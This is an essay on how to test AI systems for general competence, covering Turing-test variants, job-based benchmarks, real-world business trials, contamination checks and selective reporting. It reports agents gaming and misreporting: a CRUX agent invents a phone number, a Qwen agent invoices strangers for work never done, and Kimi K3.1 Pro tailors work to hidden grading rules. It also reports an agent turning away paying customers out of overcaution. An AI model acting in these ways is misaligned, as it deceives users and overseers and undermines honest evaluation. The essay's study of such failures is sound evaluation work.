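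Suppose two robots each make coffee successfully in 90% of unfamiliar homes. The first can also do 20 other chores that its developers prepared, each with 90% success, and nothing else. The second can do any ordinary chore with 90% success. Both would do equally well on the coffee test, but an extra chore could reveal the difference. If the householder picked one at random from 200 chores, including the 20 prepared ones, the first robot would complete both the coffee and the chore about 8% of the time (0.9 × 0.1 × 0.9), and the second would do so about 81% of the time.

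Householders don't pick chores at random, however, and many would ask for the washing-up. If the 20 prepared chores made up 70% of what people request, the first robot would succeed about 57% of the time, and the test would be much less informative. The examiners could rule out the most common requests, or ask the householder for a job that this home needs and the one next door probably doesn't. An uninvolved householder is most useful here, because examiners inventing chores themselves would probably think of the same ones as the developers, while the householder knows about problems particular to the home, such as a back door that only shuts if someone lifts it.

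The price is fairness, since a householder might ask for something absurd, such as moving a piano. A few rules would help:

- The chore should be one that a ten-year-old could do after a short explanation.
- The householder writes it down before the robot arrives, so that the robot's performance with the coffee can't influence the choice.
- On another day, a person who has never been in the house attempts the same chore with the same instructions. If the person can't do it either, the result doesn't count against the robot.

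Results would still be hard to compare, because one robot might get the cactus and another a jammed drawer. A company could reasonably object to being judged on one unlucky assignment, so the test would need many homes. Each would now need a human visitor as well as a robot.

Some unannounced chores would also be less new than they looked. Folding a blanket is close to folding a towel, and a robot from Figure might manage it with the skills it already has. Examiners should therefore ask the developers which chores they had prepared the robot for and report how similar the new one was to those. If the robot can't do the chore at first, they could also let the householder demonstrate it and record how many demonstrations the robot needs. This would test Adams and colleagues' prediction that a robot able to make coffee in any home would also be able to learn similar chores. A robot that waters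 the plants correctly after one demonstration would fit the prediction, but one that makes perfect coffee in 30 homes and still overwaters the cactus after ten demonstrations would not have shown competence beyond making coffee.

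## Real-world assignments and human judges

In some tests, a person asks whatever questions they like or sets a piece of real work, and a person judges whether the result is good enough. For example, a householder asks a robot to water the plants and then decides whether it has done so properly. Examiners can therefore set tasks that no software could mark, but the test's outcome depends heavily on who the judges are and what they have to decide under the rules.

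### Free questioning

In the test Alan Turing proposed in 1950, the judge may ask about anything. The judge can request a poem, then a sum, then an explanation of a line in the poem, so developers can't know the questions in advance. Judges had much less freedom in the contests that put the test into practice.

The best known was the Loebner Prize, which ran from 1991 to 2019. *Turing Test, Etc* (Seibel, 1992) describes the first contest. The organisers found ten judges through newspaper advertisements, and each judge talked for 14 minutes with each of six programs and two people. The organisers believed no program would stand a chance in open conversation, so they gave every terminal a single topic, such as Burgundy wines or Shakespeare's plays. A developer could then write remarks on it in advance.

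Some programs were still very poor. One, which was meant to have the knowledge of a seven-year-old girl, answered a question about maths with "Acts are the way we make changes." But the winner benefited from imitating human typing errors, and the judges had no training in spotting programs. When choosing the judges, the organisers had let applicants chat with ELIZA, a simple program from the 1960s that mostly echoes the user's remarks. More than half took it for a person, even though the laptop it ran on had no cables connecting it to anything.

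Two of the ten judges made the opposite mistake and marked Cynthia Clay, one of the two people at the terminals, as a computer, even though she got the highest rating for humanness in the contest. Clay knew a great deal about Shakespeare, and Seibel suspects that she knew too much to seem human. A very capable machine would also have to hide some of its knowledge to pass.

In 2014, at an event in London, a third of the judges took a chatbot called Eugene Goostman for a person, and the organisers announced that it had passed the Turing test. The program claimed to be a 13-year-old boy living in Odesa who had learned English as a foreign language. The rules suited it well. Conversations lasted only five minutes, and the pass mark was 30%. Turing had used both numbers in a forecast about machines in the year 2000, not as a standard for intelligence. Entrants could also choose a character whose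 age and background would excuse ignorance, odd grammar and changes of subject. A judge who asked a hard question and got a joke in broken English could not mark it wrong, because judges decided only whether they were talking to a person.

Longer conversations with expert judges would prevent most of these tricks, and the harder Metaculus question requires two hours with judges who are trying to identify the machine. But the judges would still be scoring how much the machine resembles a person, and a competent machine may not resemble one.

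### The Turing-AGI Test

The computer scientist Andrew Ng (2026), in *How to Test for Artificial General Intelligence*, proposes a version of the Turing test in which the judge still chooses what to ask but the machine doesn't have to imitate a human. In his *Turing-AGI Test*, the subject is either a machine or a skilled professional, and gets a computer with internet access and software such as a browser and Zoom. The judge designs several days of work that the subject doesn't see in advance. For example, the judge might train the subject as a call-centre operator, then have it take calls, with ongoing feedback. The machine passes if it does the work as well as a skilled person.

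Because the assignment is unannounced, developers can't tune their models to it. But a single assignment covers only a small part of intelligence, which is also Ng's complaint about any fixed test set. Companies already build products for call centres, and one of those might do well if the judge happened to choose that job.

The obvious remedy is to have several judges choose assignments independently. Suppose a narrow product can handle a fifth of the assignments that judges tend to think of. It would pass a test with one assignment 20% of the time, but would pass all three assignments in a three-judge test only 0.8% of the time. This calculation would not hold if the judges all chose similar assignments, such as call-centre work.

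Ng's design already includes a training period, so the pass mark would be fairer if it were based on people who had received the same training. If the three assignments were telephone support, bookkeeping and video editing, hardly anyone would be skilled at all three. A machine that learned each job as quickly as a bright newcomer would be generally competent by most people's standards, yet it could lose to three separate professionals. Comparing it with equally trained people would measure how well it learns a job, which matters more here than how much it already knew. The test would still cover only work that people can do through a computer.

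Ng expects that every system might fail, and would welcome that, because it would deflate exaggerated claims about AGI.

### Jobs as tests

Nils Nilsson's 2005 employment test is a precursor of this idea. *Mapping the Landscape of Human-Level Artificial General Intelligence* quotes his claim that real human-level AI would imply that "most of the tasks that humans perform for pay could be automated". Thousands of separate products, one for each job, could meet this condition by themselves. Nilsson argued instead for one teachable system that starts with a minimal, though still extensive, set of built-in abilities.

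Researchers have since built benchmarks from paid work, but these mostly leave out the teaching and judge only the finished product. OpenAI's GDPval (2025) takes tasks from 44 occupations, and expert reviewers grade the results. Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues point out in *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026) that people usually quote scores from GDPval-AA, a version that uses the same tasks but has a language model grade the results.

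The Remote Labor Index tests AI systems on complete freelance projects. Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues introduced it in *Remote Labor Index* (2025) for the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI. According to Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index*, it consists of 240 projects from 23 fields, including architecture, animation and data analysis, which together represent more than 6,000 hours of professional work worth over $140,000. 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026), a Chinese news report, adds that the projects came from 358 freelancers and that the median project took a person 11.5 hours. The AI system receives the client's brief and files. Human judges then compare its work with the professional's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it. The share of projects that pass is the *automation rate*.

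| Date | Model | Automation rate |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Manus, the best at launch | 2.5% |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.5 | 6.3% |
| July 2026 | Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% |
| July 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% |
| November 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 20.8% |
| November 2026 | Claude Opus 5.5 | 21.3% |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% |

The July figures come from the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. The November figures come from Anthropic, as reported in Hinchcliffe's *The Looming Labor Cliff* (2026). The best score rose more than sixteenfold in about 13 months, partly because of better harnesses. In July, each model had a desktop with over 30 professional programs, up to 24 hours per project and a second agent that criticised its work until that agent approved the work or the budget ran out. The budget was $150 per project for Fable 5 and $50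 for the others, because Fable 5 costs more to run.

#### How a job becomes a list again

To turn a job into a test item, somebody has to select part of it, write a brief, collect the files and decide what a finished result looks like. One Remote Labor Index project requires a floor plan and pictures of a redesigned bathroom, and the client has already supplied a scanned plan, photographs and measurements. An architect in practice may have to find out what needs measuring, and then adapt when the client changes their mind about the bath. Making a project self-contained enough to give to 20 different models removes much of what is unfamiliar in it.

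*Beyond the Hype AIs Struggle to Automate Remote Work*, an article from the United Nations University, notes that the index leaves out customer service, project management and anything else that requires live contact with people, which excludes Ng's call centre.

A longer list of tasks is only a partial solution. Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026), in *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, took more than 6,000 tasks from a US government catalogue of occupations and collected over 60,000 ratings from experienced workers. They found that AI had mostly improved steadily across many tasks at once rather than suddenly on a few, which is good evidence against the idea that developers are adding one narrow skill at a time. But they used only text-based tasks that a language model could attempt, so the finding doesn't extend to the other work in those occupations.

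A model's score also depends heavily on which list of tasks is used. Claude Opus 5.5 scores 73.5% on multi-hour tasks from banking, law and consulting, according to Mercor's *APEX Benchmarks*, but 21.3% on the Remote Labor Index, which also tests professional work. The scoring rules differ too, so the 52-point gap isn't purely due to difficulty, but quoting either figure alone as "the share of professional work that AI can do" would badly mislead people.

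In the Remote Labor Index, a model's success rate does not fall as projects take people longer. For example, the Center for AI Safety reports that the models it tested still cannot transcribe music, which is quick for a skilled person, but can finish in minutes some coding that would take a person hours. Martínez-Plumed and Hernández-Orallo regard failures on easy tasks as a sign of specialisation, so by their standard this pattern counts against generality. However, human working time is a crude measure of difficulty, since a long project may consist of many easy steps.

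The research organisation Epoch AI avoided some of the tidying-up by using its own staff's work. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that it gave six models 11 tasks, such as designing graphics and drafting short articles. The models had to gather the context themselves, and the organisation judged them by the standard it applies to employees. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, report that the leaders, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, earned an average of 65% of the available marks. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that a later round tested six models, including Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, and none met the employee standard. Acceptance is a stricter measure than partial marks, and more useful to an employer, because an article that earns two-thirds of the marks may still not be publishable.

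### One long assignment, read closely

Kapoor and colleagues recommend supplementing benchmarks with *open-world evaluations*, which move further from a fixed list of tasks. They worry that developers train towards a benchmark's exact tasks, and they point out that capable agents can fail for irrelevant reasons, for instance when a website's check for robots stops them. An open-world evaluation uses one task or a handful, each of which would take a person days or weeks, usually with real services and real users. People may step in when an obstacle has nothing to do with the ability being tested. Researchers then read the record of what the agent did instead of relying on a score.

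CRUX is their project for running such evaluations regularly, and its first task was to write a simple iPhone app and get it into Apple's App Store. The researchers kept the programming easy because they wanted to see whether an agent could handle the certificates, privacy policy, compliance forms, screenshots and Apple's review. They used Claude Opus 4.6 in a general-purpose harness called OpenClaw and told the agent that it was being evaluated.

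The agent took about 45 minutes to write a breathing-exercise app and submit it. Apple approved the app ten days later. The run cost about $1,000. Building and submitting the app took $25 of that, and nearly all the rest was spent checking whether Apple had replied. Without prompting, the agent found cheaper ways to check, which cut its running cost from $35 an hour to $3.

People intervened five times. Four of the interventions resulted from a crash in the harness, the researchers' own approval step before release, or Apple's ban on software clicking through security prompts. Kapoor and colleagues count only the other one against the agent, which had lost track of login details it had received earlier and recovered once a person reminded it. They acknowledge that whether to blame an agent for a crash in its harness is a matter of judgement.

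Apple's approval was a fairly weak test of quality. The app has a sound switch that does nothing, and its store screenshot has visible formatting errors. Apple's reviewers also raised no objections, so the agent never had to deal with a rejection, where a human developer's skill might have mattered.

The record showed that the agent made up a phone number when Apple's form asked for one, which the outcome alone would not have revealed. Earlier, the agent had asked for help when it needed login details. The researchers had told it that they would count avoidable requests for help, and they suspect that this encouraged it to invent the number. Measuring independence by counting interventions gives an agent a reason to make up information instead of asking for it.

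### Fifteen real businesses

Running a business is a much more open assignment, and a bank balance seems to make it easy to judge. In *Make Me a Million-Bench*, the AI company Andon Labs had three models each start five real businesses, with $1,000 per business. The 15 businesses opened on 30 November 2026 and ran for 77 hours, and all of them lost money.

| Model | Sales | Average loss per business |
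|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0 | $89 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 11 | $203 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 1 | $256 |

In *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026), each business had a bank account, a debit card, a website, email and a way to take payments. It had to deliver within 24 hours, offer easy refunds, avoid contacting strangers to make sales and sell something customers couldn't get by asking a chatbot. The models offered funeral programmes, energy-code reports for builders and, because it was December, several Santa-themed products.

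The businesses were ranked by profit, and GPT-6.2 Astra won without selling anything. It spent little on advertising, filed 21 requests for human help and interpreted the delivery rule so strictly that it turned away paying customers. 新智元's *AI开15家真公司77小时12单无一盈利* (2026) reports that the model had concluded that doing nothing would be the most profitable strategy, though more out of pessimism than from data. On profit alone, that conclusion was correct, because a program that never opened a shop would have kept its $1,000 and beaten all 15 businesses. Profit is a good measure of a business over several years, but over three days it mostly measured how little each model spent.

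The losses are also weaker evidence of incompetence than they seem. A person who started a company would usually have lost money after three days too, and nobody gave people the same task for comparison. The closest human baseline is the share of ad clicks that led to a sale, which was 1.7% for Fable 5.2 and is typically about 4% for businesses that people run. At 4%, Fable would have made about 26 sales instead of 11. That gap is too large to attribute to luck, though the 4% presumably comes from shops that had been open longer.

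Other trials also suggest that agents still struggle with this kind of work. *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop* (Landymore, 2026) describes a Stockholm café with human baristas and an AI manager. About a month after opening, the café had taken in $5,700 and spent over $16,000, some of it on 3,000 rubber gloves. Setting up any café is expensive, but the agent also kept forgetting what it had already ordered. However, Kapoor and colleagues list a small office shop that Claude eventually ran at a weekly profit, although customers could talk Claude into giving stock away.

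Simulations are easier to repeat than real-world assignments. In Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, GPT-6 Astra ends a simulated year of running a vending machine with an average of $15,515 across five runs. Its successor's five real businesses made no sales. The two tasks differ in length and type, so this comparison proves little about simulations in general, but it is a good reason not to treat the simulated balance as a forecast of real earnings.

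An outcome measure can also reward behaviour that no examiner wants. In Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026), seven agents each received $300, a computer and the instruction to make as much money as possible. After 72 hours, they had earned nothing. One agent, running on Qwen 3.8, had sent strangers invoices totalling $12,431 for work it had not done. Bottleneck Labs voided the invoices at once. If a few recipients had paid first, Qwen would have ranked first by revenue.

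### What a few trials can show

CRUX produced one success in one run, which is little evidence of reliability. An agent with only a 5% chance of success would produce the same result one time in 20, so at 95% confidence the result rules out only success rates below 5%. Statisticians call this 5% the *lower limit*. In general, if a system succeeds in all n of its trials, the lower limit is the value of p for which pⁿ = 0.05. The same reasoning gives an upper limit for a system that fails every trial.

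| Result | What it shows about the success rate, with 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 1 success in 1 trial | At least 5% |
| 5 in 5 | At least 55% |
| 10 in 10 | At least 74% |
| 30 in 30 | At least 90% |
| 59 in 59 | At least 95% |
| 0 in 5 | At most 45% |
| 0 in 15 | At most 18% |

So a model that would make a profit almost half the time could still produce five unprofitable businesses. Pooling all 15 businesses lowers the upper limit to 18%, but that figure describes a mixture of three models rather than any one of them.

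All these limits assume that the trials are independent and that they represent the situations people want to draw conclusions about. The 15 businesses were not independent, because they ran during the same three days before Christmas and under the same rules. A model that misreads a rule in one business will probably misread it in all five, so five such trials provide less information than the table suggests.

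Representative results are harder to get, partly because people prefer to publish surprises. Suppose 20 teams each try an assignment once, with an agent that succeeds 5% of the time. There is a 64% chance that at least one team succeeds, and that team is the one most likely to write a paper. Kapoor and colleagues published their plan to run such evaluations regularly, which helps if they also publish the failures. Their agent had two dry runs to find faults in the setup before the main run, so the people working with it had some practice before its single success.

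The variety of the trials also matters. Thirty successes in submitting breathing apps would show that the agent is reliable at that task, whereas succeeding at 30 out of 30 assignments drawn at random from a wide range of ordinary work would show, with the same confidence, that it can do about 90% of that range. To test general competence, examiners should therefore spend their budget on new assignments before repeats.

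A single successful run can still show that a task is possible. Before CRUX, a sceptic could have doubted that any agent would get through Apple's forms. Kapoor and colleagues value open-world evaluations mainly as early warnings of such capabilities. They told Apple about the result four weeks before announcing it, because if one agent can get an app into the store, thousands of agents may soon submit apps.

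### Choosing and checking the judges

More trials require more money and human attention. Thirty runs like the first CRUX task would cost about $30,000 at the same rate, although a better harness could avoid most of that expense. Apple's reviewers would also have to examine 30 pointless apps. Real-world testing places part of the burden on strangers, including the people who received Qwen's invoices.

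Using an AI model as the judge can save money, but it may pass too much work. The Center for AI Safety built such a judge for the Remote Labor Index and adjusted it until it agreed with human judges on the overall success rate of four older models, which was 3.3%. On work by two newer models, the judge passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, where human judges had passed 6.3%, and 18.8% of Claude Opus 4.8's, where they had passed 8.3%. The judge still ranked the models in nearly the right order, so it may be good enough for comparing them, but not for deciding whether a system has reached a given standard.

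One of GPT-5.5's bathroom designs suggests why. The picture looked good, but the model had made it with an image generator, and the three-dimensional design that should have been behind it was crude and misshapen. A judge could discover this only by inspecting the design in the right software. The automated judge, like the models it was grading, was bad at using such software. A hurried human judge who looked only at the picture would have made the same mistake, so human judges need time and the relevant skills, and both are expensive.

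Using several judges reduces the effect of individual errors. If each of three judges is right 80% of the time and they err independently, the majority is right about 90% of the time. But a bias the judges share doesn't average out. More judges at the Goostman event would have meant more people making allowances for a 13-year-old. Judges who know which work came from a machine may also be too harsh or too easily impressed, so they should see the machine's work unlabeled and mixed with work by people. The human work also provides a baseline. If the judges reject 15% of the work by paid professionals, a system whose work they accept 85% of the time has matched the professionals.

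Judges can also change their criteria once they have seen the result. The usual safeguard is to write the criteria before the test, but developers who see detailed criteria can tailor their systems to them. Judges can avoid this by keeping the criteria sealed until after the test. The criteria should include which means are forbidden and what score a system would get for doing nothing, since either would have exposed a weakness in the business trials. The judges could still add a written objection if a system met the criteria in some absurd way.

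An open assignment still can't be repeated exactly, because websites change and next year's agent may find an account of this year's test online. But Kapoor and colleagues published the complete record of their run, so other people can decide whether the crash should have counted against the agent, or whether an invented phone number should have meant a fail.

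## How tests are passed without the ability, and checks that reveal it

Examiners can't tell from a finished app, floor plan or score how a system produced it. A system may score well because it has already seen the questions, because careless wording gives the answers away, because its developer published only the luckiest of many attempts, or because it satisfies the scoring software without doing the task. Examiners can check for each of these, but every check misses some cases.

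### Questions that the system has seen

Examiners can check for contamination by writing new questions that are as hard as the old ones and comparing the scores. A system that has the ability should do equally well on both. Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024), in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, did this with GSM8K, a collection of school maths problems. They had people write 1,205 similar problems. To compare the difficulty, they gave other people 15 minutes with each set, and these people solved an average of 4.07 old problems and 4.36 new ones. Some language models were up to 8% less accurate on the new problems, but the leading models of the time did about equally well on both.

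Writing new problems by hand is expensive, especially for harder tests. In *VeRA*, Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2026) instead had a language model write a small program for each original problem. For a problem in which Alice has five apples and gives two to Bob, the program picks new names and numbers, writes the new question and calculates its answer. Before it is used, the program must also give the known answer for the original numbers. They tested sixteen models on the original and new versions of four maths tests, including two years of AIME, a competition for American school students.

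| Test | Type of problem | Old version | Fresh version |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | Easy, widely copied | 94.9% | 95.2% |
| Beyond-AIME | Hard, less widely copied | 58.3% | 57.3% |
| AIME 2025 | Hard, widely copied | 79.2% | 72.1% |
| AIME 2024 | Hard, widely copied for longer | 84.5% | 70.3% |

All 16 models did worse on the fresh versions of AIME 2024, most likely because they were familiar with the originals. Familiarity helps less on GSM8K, which is already easy for these models, and on Beyond-AIME, whose problems have not circulated as much. In some failures, the model reused a feature of the original solution that no longer applied, such as a square grid.

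The drop on AIME 2024 is less certain than it looks. The test has only 30 problems, so the average drop is about four problems, and the new numbers may have made a few of them harder. Cheng and colleagues give a margin of error of about three points either way, but they calculated it from the differences between models, so it doesn't account for an unlucky set of problems. Beyond-AIME went through the same process and showed no clear drop, which makes it less likely that harder numbers explain the drop on AIME 2024 but doesn't rule it out.

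Comparing scores also can't show how the models became familiar with the problems. Only the developers have the training data that would settle this. And the method works only where a program can calculate the answer, which excludes most everyday tasks.

*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) reports more direct evidence from base models, which are language models not yet trained to follow instructions. The researchers gave each model a few solved examples and one test question, then let it keep writing after its answer. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base wrote out other questions from the same test, often in their original order, with the correct answers. It reproduced 96% of HumanEval, a coding test, and 85% of OpenBookQA, a science test. In one coding problem, it also reproduced the original's misspelling of "example" as "examble".

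ERNIE had the highest average of four base models across 20 benchmarks, at 85.2%. When the researchers marked as wrong every question that a model reproduced word for word, ERNIE's average fell to 68.6% and it came last. This adjustment is harsh, because a model may be able to solve a question it has also memorised. ERNIE's HumanEval score fell from 100% to under 4%, and its real ability presumably lies in between. The check can also miss contamination, because it counts only exact reproductions.

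A developer can also train for a test without using any of its questions, by practising on similar ones. DeepSWE's makers wrote its 113 software tasks from scratch, which limits contamination, as Epoch AI explains. The MaxxBench experiment changed the requirements or starting code of 89 of these tasks, for example by demanding lower-case file names. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* repeated the experiment and found that Kimi K3.1 Pro's score fell from 83.8% to 68.0% and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash's from 75.8% to 62.5%. The falls are consistent with both models having adapted to the original tasks, but the changes may also have made the tasks harder. A trial with human programmers, like the one Zhang and colleagues ran for school maths, would help to separate the two explanations.

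### Clues in the questions

The options in a multiple-choice test can contain clues to the correct answers. If the correct option is the longest of four in 60% of the questions, a program that always picks the longest option scores 60% without reading the questions. Examiners can look for clues like this by showing a model only the options. A score well above 25%, the rate expected from guessing, shows that the model can pick correct answers without the questions.

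Flawed questions are easier to find than to repair. *AI-Enabled Quality Assurance for Multiple-Choice Assessment Items* (2026) discusses BenchMarker, an audit of twelve multiple-choice benchmarks. In that audit, removing badly written questions changed the ranking of models more than removing questions at random did. But when language models rewrote the flawed questions in one benchmark, about two-thirds still had at least two flaws, and more than half had a new one.

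Another defence is to pair questions so that no simple clue answers both. The Winograd Schema Challenge, a test of common sense from the early 2010s, used pairs of sentences that differ by only a word or two but have different answers, like the pair about the councilmen and the demonstrators. A program that always picks the councilmen gets one sentence in that pair right but never both, so it scores zero if examiners give credit only for complete pairs. WinoGrande later copied the design on a larger scale.

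#### Using one rule in five ways

A person who has worked out the rule of an ARC-AGI puzzle can normally do more with it than fill in one grid. Beger, Yi and Mitchell (2026), in *PotARCin*, tested whether five language models could do so too, using 400 published puzzles from ARC-AGI-1. For each puzzle, in a new conversation each time, the model had to:

- write a program that carries out the rule;
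- judge which of five pairs of grids follow the rule;
- invent a new pair that follows it;
- repair a pair that breaks it;
- work backwards from a right-hand grid to a possible left-hand one.

The share of puzzles on which the models passed all five tasks was 25 to 52 percentage points lower than the share they solved in the usual way, a gap that an ordinary ARC score would not show. Claude Opus 4.6 solved 87.6% of the puzzles in the usual way but passed all five tasks on only 37.6%. Kimi K2.5 solved only 63.4% in the usual way but passed all five tasks on 38.6%, about the same as Claude.

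Part of the drop comes from requiring a model to pass all five tasks. A model with an independent 85% chance of passing each task would pass all five only 44% of the time. The models did somewhat better than this kind of calculation predicts, because a puzzle that is easy in one form tends to be easy in the others.

Unreliability probably explains much of the rest. GPT-5.4 passed all five tasks on 185 puzzles in one run and 188 in another, but only 146 puzzles were in both groups. Beger and colleagues retested it on 20 puzzles where it had passed everything. Giving it the five different tasks once each exposed a failure in 25.5% of trials, while giving it one kind of task five times exposed a failure in 20.2%. Repeating one task therefore found about four-fifths as many failures as varying the task.

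Beger and colleagues also show that a model can program the right rule and still misapply it. They emphasise that the models contradicted their own correct programs. When a model's program was right and its response to another task was wrong, the two agreed in only 21.1% of cases. That figure is less useful, because a wrong response should nearly always conflict with a correct program.

On 50 new puzzles, the five models passed all five tasks only 1% to 8% of the time. Familiarity with the published puzzles may explain some of the difference, since at least one of the models had trained on them, but the new puzzles are probably also harder. Beger and colleagues didn't measure how often ordinary people pass all five tasks, and people would surely make mistakes on some of them.

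An altered puzzle also has to be fair. In one original puzzle, a grey cell in each row of a three-by-three grid determines the row's colour. A broader version extends the rule to wider grids by dividing each row into three regions. When Beger and colleagues checked the models' programs on broader versions like this, only about 3% were correct. But a solver who had seen only the narrow grids had no reason to expect the wider ones, so most of these failures are weak evidence about the models.

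### The best of many attempts

Suppose a company builds ten versions of a model, each of which would get 70% right on an endless supply of questions. On a test of 400 questions, the standard error of each score is √(0.7 × 0.3 ÷ 400), or about 2.3 percentage points. The best of ten independent scores is on average 1.54 standard errors above the mean, or about 73.5%. The company can truthfully publish that score even though none of its models is better than the others.

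In practice, versions of one model tend to miss the same questions, which leaves less room for luck. Yang and Chen (2026), in *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, measured the correlation between the scores of closely related models. It was 0.46 when they treated the individual questions as a random sample and 0.92 when they treated whole subjects as the sample. A correlation of ρ multiplies the expected gain from picking the best version by √(1 − ρ). The table shows the expected best score in the 70% example.

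| Versions tried | Independent scores | Correlation of 0.46 | Correlation of 0.92 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70.0% | 70.0% | 70.0% |
| 2 | 71.3% | 70.9% | 70.4% |
| 10 | 73.5% | 72.6% | 71.0% |
| 27 | 74.6% | 73.4% | 71.3% |

The last row uses the number of versions that Meta tested privately in a single month before it released Llama 4. The number comes from *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025), a study of Chatbot Arena, the leaderboard now called LMArena, where users see two anonymous answers and vote for the better one. A few companies could test many versions there and withdraw any scores they didn't like. Some of the researchers worked for Cohere, whose models compete on the leaderboard, so they had a stake in the findings.

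Companies whose models appear on the leaderboard more often also get more data to train on. Singh and colleagues estimate that Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of all the Arena's data. In one experiment, they raised the share of Arena data in a model's training from zero to 70%, and its win rate on a related test went from 23.5% to 49.9%.

Trying several versions and releasing the best is ordinary engineering, and the winner may really be better. The published score is misleading because the developers used that same score to choose the winner. The simplest check is to test the winner again on new questions, where the model in the example would average 70%.

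Outsiders who can't do this can at least estimate how many hidden versions a company could have tested before its model's lead stopped being convincing. Yang and Chen calculate this number under different assumptions about how similar the versions are. In their examples, 27 related versions call for the same extra caution as 5 to 19 independent ones. The method can't show how many versions a company tried, and it doesn't cover cases where a company keeps adjusting its model in response to earlier scores.

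Often, however, small score differences are a bigger problem than hidden attempts. Yang and Chen examined 394 pairs of adjacent models on the Open LLM Leaderboard. In 391 of them, the difference was too small to be statistically convincing even if nobody had tried hidden versions. One of the other three leads would stop being convincing if the company had tried three or more hidden versions.

To prevent selective reporting, Singh and colleagues want leaderboards to publish every score, including those of private versions, and to limit how many versions a company can test at once, for example to three.

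### Satisfying the scoring software

Benchmarks usually mark coding tasks by running hidden tests on the finished program. These tests check only what their writers thought of, so a program may pass without doing what the instructions asked. Researchers call exploiting such a gap *reward hacking*. Scoring rules can encourage milder forms. Kapoor and colleagues give the example of multiple-choice medical questions, where a model can raise its score by always guessing, which would do harm in a clinic.

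Kimi K3.1 Pro seems to have tailored its work to the hidden grading rules of Terminal-Bench, a set of computer tasks for agents. According to *Benchleaking Is Accelerating*, Schaeffer and Räuker found in November 2026 that the model stated grading rules missing from its instructions in 23.3% of its attempts, while its predecessor, Kimi K3, never did. A replication on Terminal-Bench 4.0 found such rules in K3.1 Pro's work on nine of 63 tasks and in K3's work on one.

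In one of these tasks, the model had to harmonise a tune in the style of Bach. When the researchers asked it to list its instructions, it included the note ranges that the hidden tests allowed for all four voices, though the instructions gave no ranges. In another task, it considered making a further correction to a calculation but decided against it because it wrongly believed that its instructions forbade it. The hidden test accepted its answer.

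A few of these cases may be coincidences, because a musician could guess sensible ranges for four voices and another AI model did the counting. A better check is to change the task so that it contradicts the hidden rule. When Schaeffer and Räuker did this, Kimi K3.1 Pro kept applying the old rule, which is hard to explain as good judgement.

Examiners can also set tasks that have no honest solution. If the hidden tests contradict the instructions, a program can pass only by violating the instructions. The benchmark ImpossibleBench (2025) uses coding tasks of this kind.

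The pass rate on impossible tasks doesn't show how far a system's ordinary score is inflated. Suppose a system solves 70% of ordinary tasks and passes 30% of the rest by exploiting the tests. It scores 79%, nine points too high. A system that exploits tests at the same rate but can solve 95% of the tasks gains only 1.5 points. Systems may also behave differently when they detect that a task is impossible.

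Auditors can also look for faults in the scoring software. *TestJack* (2026) audits coding benchmarks for solutions that pass the tests but fail closer checks, and for tasks whose instructions omit necessary details. Its counts depend on the benchmark version, because maintainers keep correcting the benchmarks.

Faulty scoring can also mark correct solutions as failures. *WorkBench Revisited* (2026) scored GPT-4 at 49% on the original version of a benchmark of office tasks and 57% on the corrected version. Examiners who tighten their tests to stop exploits should also check that the tests still accept every correct solution.

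Reading the record of a system's work can reveal exploits that the tests miss. Kapoor and colleagues say that reward hacking is common when agents work without supervision. But the record of a long run can contain hundreds of millions of tokens, and they warn that no analysis is certain to catch everything important.

### Cheating or side effect?

These checks can show that a score is inflated, but not whether anyone meant to inflate it. A test question may enter training data because a developer put it there, or because someone posted it on a website that the developer later copied along with millions of others. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) points out that both kinds of overlap can stay hidden unless developers report them. It calls for publishing results for each question, since an overall score doesn't show whether a gain comes from real improvement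 or contamination.

ERNIE's long recitations suggest that its training data included complete test files, not just scattered quotations, though somebody may have included the files by mistake. Developers can also train to the test without bad intent. Kapoor and colleagues observe that some leading software platforms for testing agents are also platforms for training them, so developers may routinely train on tasks very like those in the test.

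Reward hacking can go against a developer's wishes, because training that rewards high scores also rewards any trick that produces them. Companies that withdraw bad scores from a leaderboard do so deliberately, though Chatbot Arena allowed it.

Examiners can discard a score without deciding whether anyone is to blame. An accidental false pass misleads a customer choosing whether to buy a model as much as a deliberate one does. An accusation of cheating needs further evidence, such as internal messages showing that the developer knew the test had leaked and published the score anyway.

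### How the system learned

In a comment on Goertzel and Wigmore's post, Loosemore suggested judging a machine partly by its learning history. He said this was a gut feeling and that he could do little to make it more rigorous. Goertzel thought developers could stage such a history, and joked that they could then present it as a model of how the brain develops.

A developer can easily stage learning when it writes the robot's training history, but staging is much harder when examiners choose the lessons. Examiners could take two copies of a robot that apparently can't make coffee, teach one to make it, and give the other the same amount of practice at folding towels. If both can then make coffee, the robot already had the skill before the lessons.

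A more careful fake would hide its stored coffee-making skill until after a coffee lesson. The examiners could, for example, teach the robot to make coffee with a device invented for the test, so that the stored skill would help little. The robot might still combine stored skills with a little real learning, so the examiners would have to report how much of the lesson was new.

This would be difficult with today's language models, which acquire most of their knowledge in one long, expensive round of training. Developers could keep copies of a model from several stages of training and let examiners test them, but outsiders would have to trust that the copies were genuine.

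Strictly requiring a learning history would also fail a robot that left the factory already able to do almost any chore, no matter how well it coped with an unfamiliar kitchen. So a learning history works better as supporting evidence than as a condition of passing.

### When tests agree or disagree

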